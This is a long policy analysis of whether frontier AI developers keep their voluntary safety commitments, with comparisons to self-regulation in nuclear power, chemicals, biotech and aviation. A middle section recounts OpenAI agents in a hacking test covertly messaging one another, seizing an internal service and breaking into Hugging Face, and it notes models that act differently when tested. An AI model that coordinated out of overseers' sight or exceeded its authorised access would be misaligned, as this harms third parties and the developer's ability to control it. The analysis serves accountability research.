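Amodei therefore asked the government for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few leading companies that control the pace of progress could also protect their prices and shut out newcomers. A narrow waiver would reduce that risk. It could cover safety standards and limits on specific dangerous training, exclude prices and customers, and require officials to attend the talks and publish the result.

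Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limits itself. Companies that obey the same statute have not conspired, and the statute would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pact, though not developers in China. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers and protect American models from theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. If those measures fail, fear of a careless rival will again put pressure on the companies, and on Congress as well.

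## Have developers kept their promises?

Self-governance among rival developers lasts only if they keep their promises. Frontier developers have made public promises since 2023, so outsiders can now check some of those promises against what the companies did.

### How to judge a promise

A kept promise is good evidence for self-governance only if it was specific, outsiders can check it, and the company might well have acted differently without it. If a developer promises to take safety seriously, nobody could ever show that it had broken the promise. If it promises to publish test results with every major model, anyone can check by visiting its website on launch day. A promise to measure how well its models write software is also specific, but the developer would do this anyway because customers ask about coding ability.

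Outsiders also need a way to respond when they see a broken promise. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: the company's conduct is visible, a competent body can make the company justify that conduct, and that body can impose consequences. He rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on this test because the regulator publishes its decisions, hears from advisory committees and can recall a device. A purely voluntary promise usually meets the first condition at most.

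A voluntary commitment can still have indirect legal force. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. If most developers keep a promise, a court may treat the practice as reasonable care and count a developer's failure to follow it as evidence of negligence.

### The White House commitments of 2023

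President Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to do the following:

- test their models, with outside help, for dangers such as weapons and hacking
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
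- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- develop AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, relying only on what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, and Apple scored lowest at 13.

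The weakest result among the eight concerned the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because five companies with at most two of the three points each can't bring the average above 21 percent.)

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. Some zeros also went to companies that mostly don't develop their own models.

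Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated media, partly because those with no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, often because the White House had written the commitments vaguely.

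The detailed results hint at which promises changed behavior. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that let government testers examine their models. The commercial benefit of sharing was less obvious, so it is better evidence that a commitment mattered, though the two companies might have signed those agreements anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest asking companies to report, six months after a pledge, what they have changed because of it.

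### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because signatories had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Some of the other wording gave them more discretion. For example, they agreed to assess risks before release, but during training only "as appropriate".

By Zhang and colleagues' count, eight of the 20 eventual signatories had still not published such a framework by December 2025. They were the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, along with Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. IBM and Samsung are less clear-cut cases. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

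Of the 12 companies that published a safety framework, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserve little credit for keeping the pledge. They had published theirs before the summit, so the pledge can't have been the reason. The other companies are a better test. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, written that September, counted 13 signatories without a framework that met its definition.

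Seven of the 13 companies in that 2024 count had published a policy by December 2025. Five of these (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, whose version was a draft) did so around the time of the Paris summit, according to Wildeford's list. The timing suggests that a public deadline got companies to write policies they might otherwise have put off.

The Seoul commitments did not get every developer to publish a full framework, and they set no penalty for missing the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reviewed evidence up to June 2026, still urged Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish one.

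### What the scorecards measure

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

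The frameworks lost many points for vague wording. Most said that a company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. None scored above 25 percent for stating how much risk the company would accept, and more than half scored zero on internal audit. A company that says it "may" do something can hardly break its promise, so perfect compliance with such a framework would mean little.

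Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents at face value and did not assess what the companies did. Their standard is deliberately ambitious for a young industry, and it came from earlier work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that ran the study. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

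The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, graded nine companies on broader evidence. Seven outside experts reviewed 37 indicators, including test results, incidents and whistleblower protections. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some of those indicators reflect the institute's own aims. Companies could earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it had organized against building superintelligence. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume official reports were true.

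| Assessment | What it scored | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | The safety practices of nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

OpenAI's scores of 83 percent and 33 percent measure different things. The first shows that it published evidence for most of what it promised the White House, and the second shows that its own framework left out much of what a nuclear or aviation company would promise. Neither measures how well its safeguards work. All three studies depend mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a careful company can score below a careless one if it publishes less.

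### Promises in dispute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would spend 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team responsible, called Superalignment, lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who helped lead it, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

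Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. It could therefore argue that it might still meet the pledge by July 2027.

The wording makes that hard to judge. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in 2023 and doubled its capacity annually. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. The pledge could then mean any of these:

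- a fifth of everything, or 300 units, as many people understood it
- a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of four years, or 80 units
- a fifth of one year's capacity, spread over four years, or 20 units.

OpenAI's pledge was less specific than it sounded, because the largest amount it could mean is 15 times the smallest. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met even the smallest amount, because it has not published the accounts that would show this.

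Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests, until April 16. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. It said that the March version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

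Neither set of commitments specified a number of days for publishing, so Google can reasonably argue that it kept its promises. But people used the model for 22 days before they could read about its safety tests, and Google alone decided what counted as experimental. A promise to publish on the day of first public access would have ruled out the delay, even for a model labeled experimental.

xAI's lapse was clearer. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. It published one in August. The final version of its framework, which also came out that month, dropped specific danger thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

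Companies can also withdraw a promise rather than break it. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but notes that a company can make such a change whenever it likes, with few consequences.

Counting broken promises would miss these withdrawals, and frequent policy revisions make them harder to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Keeping the old versions public at least lets outsiders see what changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies as moving from voluntary commitments toward specific requirements for testing and release, while the Future of Life Institute's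 reviewers complained that the leading developers had retreated from pledges to pause. Both can be right, since a more detailed policy may still contain a weaker promise.

### Promises that developers kept

Anthropic kept an expensive promise in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, staff could neither show that the model had crossed that threshold nor rule it out. They activated the safeguards anyway, including filters that screen for dangerous biology questions.

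In research that Anthropic had published that January, a version of those filters raised the cost of running a model by about 24 percent, and the filters sometimes block harmless questions. A company thinking only of sales would have been tempted to treat the unclear test result as a pass. Anthropic had just narrowed its security standard, so it kept its promise on slightly easier terms than it had first set. Still, this case is probably the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a developer does.

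OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the system as having reached the "High" biological threshold in OpenAI's framework and switched on the safeguards required at that level.

Developers have also kept some promises to share information. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on people who had misused its models, with details such as how many accounts it had banned. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its member companies had shared information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But it didn't say which companies had shared what, so outsiders can't check the claim.

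Developers have also let outsiders see more than they had to. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR then published its first Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

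### The Hugging Face attack

Within weeks, OpenAI's agents did something close to that. While taking a test of their hacking skills, they left messages for one another inside OpenAI's research systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack was a severe test of self-governance, because it happened inside the company, where only OpenAI's staff could have stopped it early. OpenAI later published a technical report with these dates:

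| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
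| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI quickly admitted responsibility once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face within about a day of noticing the activity, and told the public a day later. But it didn't notice the activity until six days after the attack ended, three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

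The earlier warnings are more troubling. Staff had seen agents on the internet about six weeks before the break-in, and the alerts came two weeks and six days before it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that the leaders who handle incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, and that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

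The attack would have been hard to predict from a scorecard, because a company can measure a model's dangerous abilities well and still fail to contain it. The Future of Life Institute had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because the company ran a broad range of tests and worked with many outside testers. The attack began in one of those tests.

OpenAI had made few promises to tell outsiders about serious incidents, so it may not have broken any. According to its answers to the institute's survey, its policy contained no written requirement to notify any external body of one. Anthropic had a written procedure for serious incidents, with a commander, a response team and reports to the authorities by the legal deadlines. California law required both companies to report four kinds of incident within 15 days. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already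 happened. The fourth involves a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack fits this fourth category.

### What outside investigators added

Hugging Face published its own account in July. One of its investigators, Adrien Carreira, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). This evidence from the victim supported OpenAI's claim that its models were only trying to solve the test.

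METR and Redwood Research then produced a 91-page analysis, more than twice as long as OpenAI's own. It focused on how the agents had used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warnings in the table came before that week, and OpenAI discovered the attack after it. The two groups could therefore explain what the agents did, but the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why people did not stop them. An investigator free to choose its own dates would probably have started in May.

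## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Frontier AI developers have only a short record of self-governance. But in nuclear power, chemicals, genetic engineering and aviation, companies or scientists have governed part of their own work for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power, 69 percent two years earlier, fell to 46 percent, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. By December, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recalls that a panel set up by President Carter had recommended it. No law required the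 utilities to join, but they understood that one company's actions affected them all, as the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

A presentation published by CSIS and slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, describe most of the process:

1. INPO's staff, with experienced people on loan from other utilities, visit a plant and judge its performance against standards that the industry helped to write.
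2. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade and reports to the company in confidence.
3. Chief executives see one another's grades at a closed meeting.
4. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums.
5. If managers don't act, INPO goes to the company's board, and in the last resort to the NRC.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had taken the final step only twice by 2000, and that one of those cases ended with the NRC ordering a shutdown. Peer pressure did not always work without the regulator. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO urged managers to improve for years with little success. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, and the utility's top executives left the following year, after another harsh report from INPO.

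Safety improved a great deal. Ellis told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and now usually went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, treats the change as a surprising success for self-regulation.

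The causal evidence is suggestive but not strong. Every American operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience. INPO's inspections could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

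Another explanation for INPO's success is shared liability. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor operator contribute. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favors nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with producing INPO. But in 1979 each operator owed at most $5 million per reactor, so fear of the public and the regulator probably mattered more. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988. A company with ten reactors could then lose $630 million because of an accident at another company's plant, which gave it a good reason to want strict inspections at every plant.

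### Chemicals and Responsible Care

The chemical industry lost the public's trust after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Five years later, its American trade association created the Responsible Care program and made participation a condition of membership. Companies agreed to follow more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbors. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

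King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution at 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions data that federal law required the plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from its size and type of product. Companies that joined were dirtier than others to begin with, and in the simplest comparison they then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies, that gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no evidence that joining reduced pollution.

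Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a success. That is the only kind of comparison that exists for INPO.

The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants each year, against 1.12 for non-members, but they also tended to run more dangerous plants. To separate the two effects, the study used the fact that some companies already had to cut certain air pollutants by law and so could join at little extra cost. By this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction.

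That estimate is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10 percent level and assumes that the pollution rules did not themselves affect accidents. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Adding this to the members' actual rate gives 2.25 accidents per 100 plants without the program, so the estimated reduction is about 29 percent.

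A self-regulation program might reduce accidents without reducing pollution because accidents raise a company's insurance and legal costs, and managers can prevent some of them just by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often takes expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

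Andrew King recounts in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association later tried to fix the program by changing its leadership, bringing in outside auditors and designing a way to discipline members. He thought early evidence looked promising. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) later found that compulsory outside certification, which began in 2005, had no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions either. Perhaps the auditors confirmed that companies had the right procedures without making them set harder targets.

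The program did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one company hurt others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. So companies can gain from reassuring the public even if they pollute as much as before. A shared reputation rewards safety only when outsiders can tell whether companies have become safer.

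### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that grew stricter with the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments.

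The scientists wrote the principles but did not enforce them for long. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grantees. University committees checked experiments, and NIH could withdraw grants, as it did after Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher, tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. Private companies had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, but they mostly did, while Congress considered bills that would have covered these companies.

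Competition caused trouble even here. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing other groups to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause research. Researchers appear to have respected the postponement, although it slowed some of them down in a competitive field. But Asilomar is weak evidence that the scientists' rules prevented harm. No known epidemic has come from this research, but NIH relaxed the guidelines starting in 1978 as scientists concluded that they had overestimated many of the dangers. If the danger was small, the safety record would probably have been much the same without the rules.

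Berg himself doubted that others could easily repeat the meeting. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists in 1975 worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests.

### Aviation's incident reports and delegated certification

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

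The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes names and shares the lessons. The FAA usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots might not admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses. Airlines later added their own programs, and in the late 1990s the industry and the FAA formed a joint team to find and fix the most common causes of fatal crashes. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent in the following decade.

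Nobody can say how much of this came from voluntary reporting. Airlines were also installing better collision and terrain warnings, and a rise in reports may mean more errors or more willingness to admit them. The evidence is stronger for particular hazards, because investigators can trace a report to a warning and then to a changed procedure. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary programs can help with AI too. They chose two industries in which consortia had been important to safety, so their cases help explain how such programs succeed but are weak evidence of how often they do.

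Under delegated certification, the FAA writes the design rules but lets manufacturers' own employees check much of the compliance on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, the aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Its flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Some FAA specialists who reviewed the aircraft did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during testing. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important concerns. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

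Investigators documented these failures in detail, so the evidence about this aircraft is strong. But manufacturers' employees had done such work for decades while flying became much safer, so the evidence doesn't show that delegation is always more dangerous than government inspection. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees who act on its behalf, and made interference with their work punishable.

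### Which conditions recur?

The cases divide the three tasks of governance differently:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The nuclear industry, in addition to the NRC's own rules | INPO, alongside NRC inspectors | INPO, through boards and insurers, with the NRC behind it |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association | Each company | The trade association, which expelled nobody |
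| Recombinant DNA after 1976 | NIH, building on the scientists' principles | University committees and NIH | NIH |
| Aviation incident reports | The FAA and NASA | Pilots and others report their own errors | The FAA |
| Delegated aircraft certification | The FAA | Manufacturers' employees, under FAA supervision | The FAA |

Only Responsible Care left all three tasks to the industry, as the strong version of self-governance would. The evidence on it is also the most discouraging, though that is partly because researchers could compare its members with other companies.

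King and Lenox attribute the contrast with INPO to the smaller number of nuclear companies, weaker economic competition and the NRC, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suspect that effective programs need penalties from informed outsiders. Lenox (2004) gives a reason in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry bears much of the harm, so each company is tempted to join for the good publicity and leave the effort to others.

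Across these cases, self-regulation seems to need five conditions:

- The industry has few companies, so that each can watch the others and none can hide in a crowd.
- The companies share a reputation, so that one company's failure hurts the rest.
- Outsiders or peers can observe performance.
- A company that performs badly faces a real sanction.
- A regulator can step in if the industry fails to act.

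A small group with a shared reputation isn't enough to make self-regulation work. About ten companies ran Japan's nuclear plants before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had come to serve them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even though companies followed formal procedures.

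*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is the best direct test of the regulator's role. It studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including plants that had promised to look for their own violations and report them. Plants were more likely to keep that promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. The plants chose whether to make the promise, so other differences between them could explain some of the results. But the study suggests that routine inspection supports self-regulation better than occasional threats do, and that self-regulation is least reliable for the companies that most need to improve.

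### Does frontier AI meet them?

Of the conditions for successful self-regulation, frontier AI best meets the one about having few firms. The NRC counted 27 INPO members, far more than the handful of leading American AI developers. But INPO covered every American nuclear plant, because reactors are hard to hide and cannot legally run without a license. An American body for AI would not cover Chinese developers or open-weight models already in circulation.

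AI developers only partly share a reputation. In 1979 an American household usually had one electricity supplier, so a utility could not win customers from a rival that had an accident. A business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic, so one developer's accident may bring its competitors new customers as well as stricter laws. Congress could strengthen the shared interest by copying the Price-Anderson Act, for example by requiring each large developer to pay up to $10 billion toward a catastrophe at any of the others. Each would then have a direct financial reason to insist on inspections. Careful companies would object, with good reason, unless they could also discipline careless ones.

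Safety is much harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses at plants that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Counting small failures would help, but it could also mislead. BP's managers took a falling rate of worker injuries as a sign that the company's Texas City refinery was safe, before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Similarly, a developer might block more harmful requests each month while its agents became more likely to escape its control.

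The Frontier Model Forum's sanctions are also weak. It publishes no grades for its members and has no known equivalent of INPO's effect on insurance premiums. It could adopt some of INPO's methods without a new law, such as having outside evaluators report a developer's failures to its board. Expelling a member would achieve less than it would at INPO, because the developer could continue to sell its models. A utility outside INPO would struggle to insure its plant, according to Devanney.

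The US government already serves as a regulator in reserve for AI. It showed in June 2026 that it could force a model offline within hours, but it has no routine inspections like the NRC's. If Short and Toffel's results carry over to AI, this is the wrong combination, because developers face sudden threats without steady monitoring. In a Live Science opinion piece, the business scholar Akhil Bhardwaj proposes an INPO-like system for AI, but he also wants compulsory reporting, independent evaluation and a state that can enforce the rules. When the presidential commission on the 2010 BP oil spill considered copying INPO, its co-chairman said any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

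Rivalry between companies is the biggest difference between frontier AI and nuclear power in INPO's early years. Utilities then had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so they could lend experienced staff to inspect one another without losing business. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods might learn how to build a better product. According to Live Science, Elon Musk recently suggested peer review of advanced models before release. Outside evaluators could review models with less risk to trade secrets, although they would know less about how each company works.

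Later experience shows that competition need not ruin a safety system. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse afterwards and improved on some measures. But INPO and the NRC were well established by then. Safety and profit also often go together for a reactor, because it earns money by running without interruption, whereas a frontier AI developer can often earn more by releasing a model sooner.

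Aviation's incident reporting system may be easier to copy than INPO, because it doesn't require rivals to inspect one another or agree on how safe a model is. Such a system needs an organization that companies trust, protection for people who report honest mistakes, and a way to remove trade secrets. OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If they had reported this anonymously to such a system, other developers could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

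## Can law make companies' own rules binding?

An anonymous reporting system would help only as long as developers chose to take part, but a legislature could require them to. It could also make their safety frameworks binding by letting each developer write its own rules and punishing it for breaking them.

### Private rules with public penalties

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed making companies' own rules legally binding in the *Michigan Law Review* in 1982, and called the idea enforced self-regulation. Each company would write rules suited to its own business and submit them to a government agency, which could approve them or send them back as too weak. The company's compliance staff would do most of the inspecting, because they know better than a visiting official where to look. If managers overruled them, the head of compliance would have to tell the agency. Breaking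 an approved rule would be an offense, as if the government had written it.

Braithwaite listed several weaknesses of his own plan. Companies might write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and nobody could fully guarantee the independence of a company's own compliance staff.

Ten years later, in *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and Braithwaite described how an agency should enforce such rules. At the base of their pyramid of options, officials try to persuade a company to fix a problem. If it doesn't, they move up to a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, the suspension of its license and finally the loss of it. Most cases should end at the base, because managers know that penalties will follow if they don't fix the problem. Punishing every slip would make well-meaning companies defensive, but companies could easily exploit an agency that only used persuasion.

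The penalties in the middle of the pyramid are as important as those at the top. If an agency's only penalty is to shut a company down, managers can guess that the agency will rarely dare to use it.

### The White House Accord

A pure pledge has only the base of the pyramid. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one on September 29, 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

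1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

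The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warned that such meetings might raise antitrust concerns.

The accord set no penalties or deadlines and named no auditors, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord says that turning the measures into law may make sense over time, but the companies write the controls, choose the auditor and decide what to do about the findings.

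It also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or leave the most serious risks out of the audit. The gap she describes is real, though her own company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

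Some deadlines followed on December 3, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The White House did not announce an auditor's name or a penalty for missing a date.

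The order of these steps is odd, because an auditor hired in December might have no agreed standard to audit against until the end of January. But outsiders can now check whether each company has hired an auditor, which they could not do in September.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

A company's voluntary promise can have some legal force even if no statute mentions AI. American law offers three main ways to sue over such a promise, and each protects a different group of people.

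One way is through the law on deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012 the FTC put Facebook under an order over the company's privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A developer that advertised its compliance with the White House Accord but never hired an auditor could face a similar case.

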